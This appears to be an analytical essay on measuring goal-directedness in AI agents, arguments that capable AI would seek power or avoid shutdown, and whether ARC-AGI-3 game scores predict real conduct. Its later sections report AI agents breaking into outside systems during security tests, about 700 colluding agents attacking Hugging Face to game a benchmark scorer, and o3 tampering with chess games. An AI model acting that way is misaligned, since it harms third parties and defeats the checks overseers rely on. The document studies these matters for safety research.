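They prove that if an agent's actions can affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent will appear at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. Suppose someone's work brings them closer to owning a house only by increasing their savings. A wish for savings will then predict how they work at least as well as a wish for a house does. An observer therefore can't tell from this behaviour whether they want money for itself or only as a means to the house, and would have to see what they do once they can afford the house.

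MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the measure requires the ability to try out different behaviour in the environment, and that it may be too demanding to calculate in large environments. The score can also be misleadingly low if the observer considers the wrong outcomes. For example, a mouse that wants to stay in the shade may look aimless to someone who only considers cheese. They conclude that a low score means a lack of evidence for goal-directedness, so an agent that scores low may still be goal-directed.

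### Looking inside a model

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, try to find out what the agent perceives. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, as it moved through grids with walls towards a goal square. The model was given the whole grid as text, so it didn't have to explore or remember anything. This avoids the memory problem that makes Astra's scores hard to interpret, but it leaves out much of what makes ARC-AGI-3 hard.

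The model chose worse moves as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so the model was responding to the task rather than favouring one direction. It succeeded in all 100 runs in which it had to fetch a key to get past a locked door.

The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17% of them. Of its moves off the best route, 75% took it closer to the key. In another grid, two routes to the goal were equally short, and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without a key, but with about 100 pairs of runs this difference could easily be due to chance.

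Arghal and colleagues suspect that GPT-OSS-20B had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games, and did not always suppress this association when it didn't apply. Langosco and colleagues' agent had learned from reward to hoard keys, while GPT-OSS-20B seems to have been distracted by a familiar word. In both cases a useless object diverted a capable agent. But a detour in one run out of six doesn't suggest that GPT-OSS-20B had replaced its goal with another.

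The researchers also looked inside the model, partly because it might lack the ability to do better and partly because a system could in principle fail a test on purpose to serve some other aim. They used *probes*, small networks trained to read information from the numbers a model computes as it works. One probe identified what was in each cell of the grid with about 70% accuracy. The resulting map placed the model and the goal within two steps of their true positions on average but showed the walls poorly. Another probe correctly predicted the model's next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, so the model had formed part of its plan before it wrote an answer.

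The researchers then compared the model's moves with the map the probe had recovered. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on that map. They conclude that many of the failures came from a poor picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The idea is sound, but the figure probably overstates the case. In open space, two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal, so a wrong move can easily fit a slightly different map by luck. And if the model acted on the recovered map, its moves should fit that map better than they fit the real grid. They fit it slightly worse, at 82.5% against about 87%. Arghal and colleagues reply that the probe was limited to a single cell for the goal, while the model's own representation was less precise. Allowing several candidate cells raised the fit above that for the real grid, but more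 candidates make almost any move easier to explain.

A direct test would be to change the map inside the model and see whether its moves change to match. In the researchers' first attempt, altering one layer at a time had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they altered all layers together at particular places in the text. So the probes show that the model contains the information, but not yet that it uses the recovered map to choose its moves.

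*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gap in language models, which represented a goal internally while carrying it out but did not consistently keep pursuing it when they met obstacles. Finding a goal inside a model with a probe therefore can't replace testing whether the model persists.

### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that none of these methods can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections are puzzle cases for the method of MacDermott and colleagues. If there is no cheese in the grid, a mouse that wants cheese can do no better than wander, so it behaves just like a mouse that doesn't care. If a stone replaces the mouse, staying still is the best it can do, so it seems to want cheese as much as anything could.

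MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives zero for both the mouse and the stone, because nothing either does affects whether it gets cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is then also the highest possible score, which makes every behaviour equally goal-directed. But if the score measures evidence, zero is correct, because wandering in an empty grid is no evidence that the mouse wants cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that Everitt and colleagues' approach could ease these problems by accounting for ability. For a stone, that formula divides zero by zero and gives no score, which seems reasonable.

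Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour. In each example, the possible goals predict the same behaviour in most situations, and more could always be added to the list.

Researchers can often make the distinctions that matter by changing the situation, as Woodward did when she swapped the toys in her experiment with infants. The problem is also smaller when they study a goal that somebody supplied than when they look for goals that nobody supplied. Everitt and colleagues, for example, ask only how fully a model pursues the goal in its prompt, so they don't need a complete list of its possible goals.

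Goals are also harder to infer when agents interact. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away. That mouse may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be trying to mislead its rival. To judge its goals, an observer has to model what each mouse believes about the other, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable. This problem would affect attempts to measure goals in a company or a market, but it doesn't affect ARC-AGI-3, where a single player faces a game with fixed rules.

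Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful about looking inside a model for goals, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not tell from a network's weights which task the network had learned. This is a fair reason to doubt that one detector could find goals in every model. It is a weaker objection to the method of Arghal and colleagues, who trained their probes on the activity of one particular model as it worked.

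They conclude that a score describes how well a chosen framework fits a system, not a property of the system alone. They propose watching how agents behave in realistic simulations, without first assuming that the agents have goals. But they don't consider the existing measures misguided, as long as researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. That allows the more modest use in Blocksworld. A developer would want to know that Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block less carefully when it had a tower to build, whether or not it "really" had a goal.

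### Predicting an agent in a new situation

Even a perfect record of an agent's behaviour may not reveal what it will do in a different environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this for an agent that knows exactly what its actions do in a familiar environment and always chooses the action it expects to work best.

In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Normally A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the system prefers B. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The system may believe that A will now work for 20% of them and B for 80%, or that A will work for 80% and B for 40%. Both sets of beliefs are consistent with everything that has happened so far, so an observer who has seen only the ordinary patients can't predict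 which treatment the system will choose.

An observer can sometimes use an agent's past behaviour to rule out certain choices under new conditions, especially if those conditions were already common among the old cases. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that something has changed, and not how, can't rule out any choice this way. The same is true if the agent's real goal may differ from the one the observer assumes and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related.

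The theorems limit what an observer can be certain of. A choice that the observer can't rule out may still be very unlikely, and the theorems don't show that past behaviour is useless as a guide. They are consistent with the earlier result from Richens and colleagues, which recovers an agent's world model by giving it many goals in the same environment. Bellot and colleagues show that observers can predict the agent more precisely when they see it in several environments, have data about the new one, or know something about its causal structure.

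Moving the coin in CoinRun was a revealing test, but the researchers could design it only because they knew which two explanations they wanted to separate. An observer who doesn't know what will change in a new environment can't choose the right test in advance.

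## What arguments about power-seeking require of an agent

People who expect advanced AI to seek power are predicting how it would act in situations nobody has observed, where it could take control away from humans. Past behaviour is a limited guide to such situations, so they argue mainly from what a capable agent with goals would have reason to do. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the argument as six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. The short names in this table come from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of the argument by the philosopher Thorstad (2026).

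| Premise | What it claims will be true by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Possibility | People can build, at a price they can afford, AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems |
| Alignment difficulty | It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than systems that sometimes would but still look attractive to deploy |
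| Power-seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total |
| Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power |
| Catastrophe | The loss of power destroys humanity's long-term potential |

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 5%, and by May 2022 at more than 10%.

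### Three properties and a weak sense of "goal"

The first premise describes systems with three properties. A system has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It engages in *agentic planning* if it uses models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It has *strategic awareness* if those models cover the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. Roughly, it could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and it would use this knowledge in its plans.

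Carlsmith requires very little for a system to count as pursuing an objective. The system only has to come close enough to planning that people can predict its behaviour by assuming it plans. The objective doesn't have to be simple, long-term or constant, and the system doesn't have to store it as an explicit formula or maximise anything. Somebody else can supply the objective, so a system that plans only when it has a task still counts. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and plans with it, meets this standard. A thermostat doesn't, and neither does a language model that writes a business plan only because the prompt asks for one, since it isn't choosing its words to bring about a result in the world.

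By this standard, GPT-6 Astra engages in agentic planning when it plays ARC-AGI-3, because it works out the rules, writes a plan in its notes and carries it out. This does not establish strategic awareness, which Carlsmith says the Go program AlphaGo lacks because its models cover only the board. Any model of ls20 likewise covers only the game. Unlike AlphaGo, however, Astra has also read a great deal about the world outside the game, and Carlsmith had already observed that training on internet text makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its strategic situation.

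### Two doors

The argument also needs a reason why such planners would seek power. The usual one is *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. Carlsmith compares this with money, noting that most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, even though few devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company.

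*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of this idea. A small example shows most of the reasoning. An agent faces two doors that lock behind it. The left door leads only to end state A, while the right door leads to a lobby from which the agent can go on to end state B, C or D. The agent stays forever in whichever end state it reaches and cares only about its average reward over time, so rewards along the way make no difference.

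If an observer knows nothing about the agent's goal and treats the rewards of the four end states as independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four end states are behind the right door, so the right door is optimal with a probability of 75%.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state $s$ and a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which sets how much the agent cares about later rewards,

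$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward for being in $s$, and $V_R^*$ is the most total reward the agent could collect starting from $s$ under reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can't change where it already is. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, A has a power of 0.5, the average of one draw, and the lobby has a power of 0.75, the average of the highest of three.

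The proof doesn't require the rewards to be independent. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. The 10 is behind the right door in 18 of these and behind the left door in six. "Most" in the theorem means most ways of shuffling a reward function. The theorem doesn't establish how likely each one is to be an agent's actual goal.

Shutdown is like going through the left door, because an agent that has been shut down can't reach any other state. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents which maximise average reward would tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it best to stay alive, even though most of those functions don't resemble the game's score.

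The argument depends on the agent being patient. An agent that cares only about its next reward will compare A with the lobby and ignore B, C and D. It is as likely to prefer one as the other, so the right door loses its advantage. Carlsmith therefore considers short-term objectives one of the more promising ways to make planners safer, although he expects demand for AI that can run companies and other long projects.

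### From perfect agents to trained ones

The theorem covers agents that always act optimally in an environment with finitely many states, all of them visible. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real systems rarely act optimally and usually see only part of their environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the optimality requirement. Its result covers any decision-maker that is "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing a setting, such as its goal, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. This includes every agent whose choices depend on the expected utility of outcomes.

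But an AI system's goals come from training, which rules out most possible goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore consider only the *training-compatible goal set*, the goals that fit the rewards the agent received in training. They assume that the agent has learned one of these goals and then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or avoid doing so. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown.

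The example of the doors shows why training might not help. Suppose the agent trained in another part of the building and never saw A, B, C or D. Its training rewards shaped what it wants in familiar places, but they are compatible with any assignment of rewards to those four states. If all assignments are equally likely, the right door is again best three times in four.

The crucial assumption is that we can predict little about what an agent will want in new states from what it learns in familiar ones. The CoinRun agent, which learned to run right instead of going for the coin, partly supports this. But moving the coin in a small share of the training levels largely fixed the problem, so a little well-chosen training can determine much of how an agent behaves in new situations.

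### What counting goals can't settle

Thorstad objects that the result depends on how one counts states. He imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. In the example with the doors, suppose the left door leads to nine such states instead of one. Nine of the 12 end states are then on the left, so the left door is best three times in four, which reverses the earlier result. Yet it is hard to believe that developers could make an agent safe by giving it more harmless things to do.

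A defender can reply that an intelligent agent would see that the nine states are nearly the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but points out that it relies on a view about what agents care about, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to require no such view. I think this is right, and that the defender should accept that the argument depends on such a view. It is reasonable to expect the world outside a shutdown state to contain more things an agent might care about than the shutdown state does, but this is a claim about agents and the world, and it doesn't follow from the theorem.

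Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about actual agents by shuffling their goals. He puts a value of 1 on helping an old lady across the street and −100 on robbing her. If someone swapped these numbers, he would rob her, but nothing in his upbringing made him likely to turn out that way. Adding blackmail and murder as options increases the number of wicked ways to shuffle his values without making him any more likely to be wicked. He argues that a superintelligent system with decent training would likewise have good values, for reasons unrelated to how many of the possible shuffles are wicked.

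This objection works against the original theorem, but against Krakovna and Kramar it also needs the premise that training would produce good values in unfamiliar situations. Thorstad's evidence is that language models understand morality fairly well. He told GPT-4o, already an old model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Carlsmith had anticipated this kind of evidence, pointing out that an agent that wants only bananas could learn exactly what people approve of and behave accordingly for as long as that earned it bananas. The difficult part is making a system pursue the right objective for its own sake, and what a model says it would do is weak evidence that training has achieved this.

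### How much power, and at what cost?

Thorstad writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He uses this example to separate claims that people often confuse. Power may be useful for many goals even if few agents pursue it, and many agents may pursue some power without wanting enough to permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe requires agents that want that much power, and Thorstad thinks neither the theorems nor the known cases of misaligned training establish this. Turner and colleagues write that they don't yet formally understand when agents seeking power would disempower others.

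Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state that seeks power doesn't necessarily obliterate its competitors, since it may care at least modestly about their people.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, examines how far randomly chosen desires would lead rational agents towards the same means. Such desires produce some biases, including one towards choices that leave less to chance and one towards preserving the agent's present desires, but a bias can be slight. Suppose an agent can have outcome A for certain, B for certain, or a coin toss between C and D, and that its desires for the four outcomes are independent and spread evenly. The coin toss is best 29% of the time and each certain outcome about 35% of the time, so an observer who knew only this could not predict the agent's choice with much confidence. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a bias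 towards preserving options but argues that disempowering humans could close some off, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

Carlsmith has since conceded part of this criticism. In an essay from his later series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith writes that he had left instrumental convergence "too amorphous", and that having *some* incentive to seek power doesn't make seeking it the best choice overall. His example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. One way to write her decision is that she steals if

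$$p\,(A-I)-(1-p)\,F>S,$$

where $p$ is her chance of success, $A$ is how much she wants the money, $I$ is how much she dislikes lying and stealing, $F$ is how much she fears getting caught, and $S$ is how satisfied she would be if she just carried on with her job. Suppose $A=10$, $I=4$, $F=8$ and $S=2$. With even odds of success, stealing is worth −1 and she stays honest. With a 95% chance it is worth 5.3, and she steals. Her desires are the same in both cases.

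Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a compatible conclusion by a different argument. He accepts that there is some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it has limited use for predicting what future agents will do. He argues that it should predict more if agents have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. Carlsmith's framework suggests why. An AI system that could take over easily would have little reason to fear failure, and if it had many possible ways to do so, it could probably find one it had no scruples about. It would then need only a modest desire for what power could bring in order to seek it. The strongest case for expecting power-seeking therefore assumes an agent with an overwhelming advantage, which a player doesn't have in a game of coloured squares.

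### Does competence bring wanting with it?

None of these theorems connects skill in unfamiliar situations with having goals. The strongest argument for that connection comes from Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* (2023), he claims that an AI system that succeeded at long and difficult tasks without coming to want more things would be "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise".

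In Soares's "behaviorist sense" of wanting, a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles. People might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself back in, whatever was going on inside it. Long projects in the real world are full of obstacles that nobody foresaw, so a system that completes them has to keep finding ways around them to reach its target, which is already most of what Soares means by wanting.

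ARC-AGI-3 fits this argument unusually well. The private games differ from one another, each level adds something new, and Astra reaches the winning state in nearly all of them. So Astra wants to win in the behaviourist sense, much more than the models that failed in March did. By Soares's definition, the rise in scores during 2026 was also a rise in how much the models wanted to win.

The definition doesn't settle whose goal it is. The prompt tells Astra to win, and Astra would presumably have tried to lose if the prompt had told it to. A system that wants whatever its current instruction asks for differs from one that brings its own aims to every task. A commenter on the post holds that language models with suitable training, prompts and software already want things, and that wanting comes in degrees. Someone who defends Soares this way can agree that a system which wants only what its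 prompt specifies would be quite safe, while insisting that the system still wants something. But then the link between competence and wanting holds nearly by definition, and it gives little reason for alarm.

The alarming version of the argument adds that a system good enough at sufficiently hard and varied tasks would probably acquire goals besides the ones people assign it. Winning games isn't evidence for or against this claim about what training produces, because an agent with no other goals would get the same score as one that has them but plays to win when it can't pursue them.

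*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* offers some indirect evidence that long tasks require a system to keep adjusting its course. The paper introduces simple tests of traits such as persistence and adaptability, and compares the results with performance on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. Scores on one adaptability test correlated strongly with SWE-bench scores ($r=0.95$). But better models tend to do better at most things, so the correlation may reflect general ability, and the paper describes its results as preliminary.

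### Can competence stay inside the task?

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler objects that researchers had usually imagined superintelligence as the mind of a single rational agent, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. He instead describes *Comprehensive AI Services*, a large collection of systems that each provide a service, including the service of developing new AI. The collection can do almost anything, but no single system in it has to pursue a broad goal. In EA Global's *Reframing superintelligence* (2018), a talk on the same idea, Drexler says agents are useful products of such a technology but aren't central to it. A later essay, *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, applies the idea to language models.

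The games give this view some support. Playing each game is a service in Drexler's sense, with a clear beginning and end. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model's notes disappear when a game ends, and the strongest models still win most of the games. They evidently don't need a goal that lasts across games to handle an unfamiliar game.

It is less clear that competence will stay confined when tasks run for years. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive with separate systems. One generates plans, another predicts earnings, a third predicts whether a panel of people would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth splits the plan into tasks. None of them aims to maximise long-term earnings, but together they form a planner that does. Humans could do some of these jobs as a check, but they would slow the system down, and competitors might do without them. NVIDIA's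 AVO, with its separate supervisor, is a small example of such a combination.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, outlines the standard case's three reasons for expecting goal-directed AI: such behaviour is economically valuable, training may produce it by accident, and "coherence arguments" suggest that systems with some goal-directedness will develop more. Coherence arguments rest on the idea that an agent with inconsistent preferences does badly by its own standards and so has reason to become more consistent. One of Grace's objections is that "goal-directed" covers several different things. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's counterarguments* also discusses this objection. A company may pay for a system that finishes a difficult job without wanting one that would sacrifice everything else to it. If so, the economic argument supports only the milder kind of goal-directedness,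 while the argument for catastrophe may need the stronger kind.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that other work already answers Grace's objections or that they disappear if the argument is stated slightly differently. They have a good case against the view that only a perfect maximiser could be dangerous. Carlsmith's version of the argument doesn't assume one, and a system with several mild goals could still find power useful for them. But if the goals are milder, the argument must also show that the usefulness of power would outweigh everything else the system cares about, as in the case of the employee. Grace's distinction also applies to the games, which reward a player for finishing a job in few moves. That is the kind of goal-directedness that companies pay for.

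### What the games test and which premises it affects

Carlsmith thinks agentic planning is especially useful in complex and novel environments that allow little trial and error. ARC-AGI-3 nearly fits this description. The table lists the abilities the games test and the premises each one is relevant to.

| Ability | Relevance to the argument | Premises it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Lets an agent find ways to act where nobody has supplied instructions | Possibility, Disempowerment |
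| Rule learning | Builds the models that agentic planning uses, and adds to strategic awareness only if they cover people and institutions | Possibility, Disempowerment |
| Goal inference | Helps an agent work out what a user wants, without making it care | Incentives, Alignment difficulty |
| Carrying out long plans | Makes an agent useful for long projects, and would help it keep to a harmful plan too | Possibility, Incentives, Power-seeking |

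Goal inference is the one ability that could weaken the argument, because a system that is good at working out what people mean is less likely to cause serious harm through misunderstanding. But such a system could also work out what its overseers want to see and show them that.

### What the games leave out

Games such as ls20 don't test *awareness of one's own situation*, the part of strategic awareness that would let a system see that people could retrain it or shut it down. The games contain no developers, computers or off switch, and losing a life only restarts a level. A model may well have this awareness from its training text, but it doesn't need it to win, so a model with a perfect score could have a great deal of it or none.

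The games also end, whereas an agent has reason to gather power for later only if it has *objectives that outlast the task*. Carlsmith lists a long enough time horizon among the conditions for dangerous behaviour. A system with ten minutes to finish some code might in principle benefit from hacking into extra computers, but it wouldn't have time. Whether a rational agent would try to make its objectives last is disputed. Gallow finds a bias towards preserving desires, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

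Finally, the games offer no *chance to gain real influence*. Everything a player can acquire in ls20, such as pellets that restore its moves, is worthless once the game ends. In Carlsmith's terms, the player has no "rogue option", so its good conduct is no evidence that it would turn one down. Harnesses that let a model write and run programs come somewhat closer to offering such a chance, but the benchmark doesn't score what a model does with it.

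### Necessary, sufficient or neither

Competence at novel games is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for any of the six premises, and the reasons differ by premise.

| Premise | Why it could be true without competence at novel games | Why competence doesn't establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | A system could be superhuman at hacking or persuasion because it has trained on them | The games test planning, but not strategic awareness or skill at tasks that bring power |
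| Incentives | Companies already want agents for work in familiar settings | Useful agents might turn out not to need strategic awareness |
| Alignment difficulty | Training can give even a simple agent the wrong goal, as in CoinRun | Developers choose the goal, and the score doesn't show what else the agent wants |
| Power-seeking | An agent could seek power by well-known means, such as stealing a password | The player's objective can end with the game |
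| Disempowerment | Many systems could gradually gain control through familiar work | People can limit what an agent has access to, and can resist |
| Catastrophe | It depends on what humanity would lose | A score has no bearing on that loss |

GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics before it scored poorly on the official test. Carlsmith counts scientific research among the tasks that bring power, so a system can come close to advanced capability while doing badly at these games. The zero scores in March were therefore a poor reason to dismiss the first premise.

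Disempowerment comes closest to requiring what the games test. People who were losing control would change passwords, cut off power, set traps and invent defences that no AI system had met in training. A system that couldn't learn how a new obstacle works, or that lost track of its plan whenever one appeared, would probably lose unless it had an enormous advantage elsewhere. The best frontier models no longer have this weakness when the rules stay fixed and a designer has chosen the goal, though in early 2026 it was reasonable to hope that they did.

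## Whether game scores track conduct outside games

Some models that could hardly play ARC-AGI-3 had already caused trouble in the real world. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to another organisation's computer system during a security test. The released version scored 0.25% on ARC-AGI-3 in March. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes this case and three similar ones. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

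Opus 4.6 may therefore have taken the whole thing for an exercise. That matters for judging its motives, but anyone who concluded from its game score that it couldn't break into a real system would have been wrong. Such incidents seem to have been rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as these four.

### Who attacked Hugging Face?

A much larger incident followed in July, when OpenAI agents taking a security benchmark called ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, an organisation that assesses dangerous abilities in AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they found that about 1,200 agents had contacted one another, although OpenAI meant to keep them isolated, and that about 700 of them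 joined the attack.

SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the investigators estimated 95% of the attackers used an unreleased OpenAI model and 5% used GPT-5.6 Sol. By that estimate, about 35 agents used Sol, which had scored 7.8% in ARC Prize's official test on 9 July, two days before the attack began.

The other 665 or so are harder to use as evidence because their model has no public ARC-AGI-3 score. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Wijk and colleagues call it "highly-persistent", and it might have played the games well. So the attack is weaker evidence than the January case against inferring that a model is safe because it fails the games. It shows that a model with a low score took part in a serious attack, but not that such a model would have started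 one.

It also shows a gap in public benchmarks, which mostly cover models that companies have released or are about to release. Outsiders can sometimes examine other internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that began in February, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But such an assessment doesn't cover a model that a company develops a few months later.

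Sol failed at simple games but could still help attack a company, for several reasons. Its official score understated its abilities because the test discarded its reasoning after every move. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about computer security, while the games exclude familiar material on purpose. The agents could also share what they learned and build on each other's discoveries.

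None of these incidents came anywhere near giving an AI system lasting control over people. A low game score might still be some evidence that a model couldn't gain such control, but it was never good evidence that the model couldn't harm a particular company.

### Pursuing a task or seeking power

The attackers mainly wanted to find out how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked. The benchmark's developers had included software that nobody could exploit in the intended way, so many of the attackers had an impossible task and were looking for another way to pass. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* estimates that 30–40% of the targets were impossible and thinks the benchmark itself was a significant cause of the incident.

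In a second, similar case from the summer, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents partly to lax security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task".

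Under the broad definition in the background section, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were seeking power, as is a player who collects pellets in ls20, although Hugging Face's systems belonged to somebody else. But Carlsmith's argument concerns agents that keep gathering power over people, and most of the evidence from July suggests a smaller aim. The agents had little use for the access beyond passing the test, and they tried much harder to fool the scorer than to hide from humans.

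Some agents took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, to get information for the others, which fits this reading less well. An agent that cared only about its own result would have no reason to do this. Some of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have thought they had little to lose, but that doesn't explain why they wanted to help.

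The agents also passed work to one another. The agent that first set up the group's main means of communication gave its research to a newcomer, which then organised hundreds of others. I suggested earlier that developers could restrain an agent by limiting what it carries from one task to the next, but in July the agents got around such a limit. Although individual agents came and went, their project lasted for days and wound down only after many of their runs had ended.

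Agents with presumably similar abilities also behaved differently. About 90% of those active in the group when the attack began took part. One agent that declined wrote in its reasoning that the activity was malicious and should be avoided. Another helped with the attack but later vetoed a plan to deceive people. Nearly all the attackers ran on the same model, and no one could have used a single score for that model to predict which agents would refuse.

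### When a player can't win fairly

Failure can even lead an agent to misbehave. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) discusses an experiment by Palisade Research in which language models played chess against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them. The researchers told the models to win and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o3 won no games fairly but tampered with the game in 88% of its runs. The older o1-preview tried to do so in 36% of 123 runs.

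A model that could beat Stockfish would have had much less reason to cheat than o3 did, yet o3 would look harmless to someone who saw only its record of fair wins.

The prompt told the models to win, and a model might reasonably take that to mean by any available method. I think this is a good reason not to describe the result as a desire for power, because the models were pursuing the goal they were given. It is less reassuring about what they would do elsewhere, because people often ask for a result without listing everything an agent mustn't do to get it, and they expect the agent to infer those limits.

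ARC Prize reports better conduct from GPT-6 Astra. The PRO-LONG harness ran Astra's code inside a *sandbox*, an enclosed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. ARC Prize states in a footnote to its analysis that it observed no evidence of Astra trying to break out. This is good news, but Astra is very good at these games and was likely to win by playing them, so it had less to gain by cheating than o3 had against Stockfish, or than the agents with impossible tasks had in ExploitGym.

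ARC Prize could make this a harder test by including a few levels that nobody can finish. An honest agent would try for a while and then report that it was stuck, while an agent determined to win might start looking for the file that stores the score. The researchers would have to isolate the test from any real system.

### Do better players cheat less?

Two groups have measured how often agents cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

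AISI counted how often older models broke the rules of its security tests or went beyond the tests' scope. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports the results, from 475 runs per model. The table lists both groups' rates beside the models' scores on the private ARC-AGI-3 games.

| Model | Type of task | Cheating rate | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
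| GPT-6.2 Astra | Ordinary | 0.8% | 70.3% in the standard harness, 100% with the adapter |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Ordinary | 4.1% | 81.2% in the standard harness, 97.72% presumably with an adapter |
| Claude Opus 5 | Ordinary | 14.1% | 30.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | Ordinary | 50.9% | 10.05% |
| GPT-5.4 | Security | 14.1% | 0.26% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Security | 12.6% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Security | 11.4% | 0.43% |
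| Claude Opus 4.7 | Security | 9.1% | 0.18% |

In the first four rows, models with higher game scores cheat less. With the higher score for Astra and Fable 5.2, the ranking by game score is exactly the reverse of the ranking by cheating rate. But four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so an exact reversal would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With the standard harness's scores, Astra and Fable 5.2 swap places in the game ranking, and a ranking at least that close to an exact reversal would occur by chance about 17% of the time.

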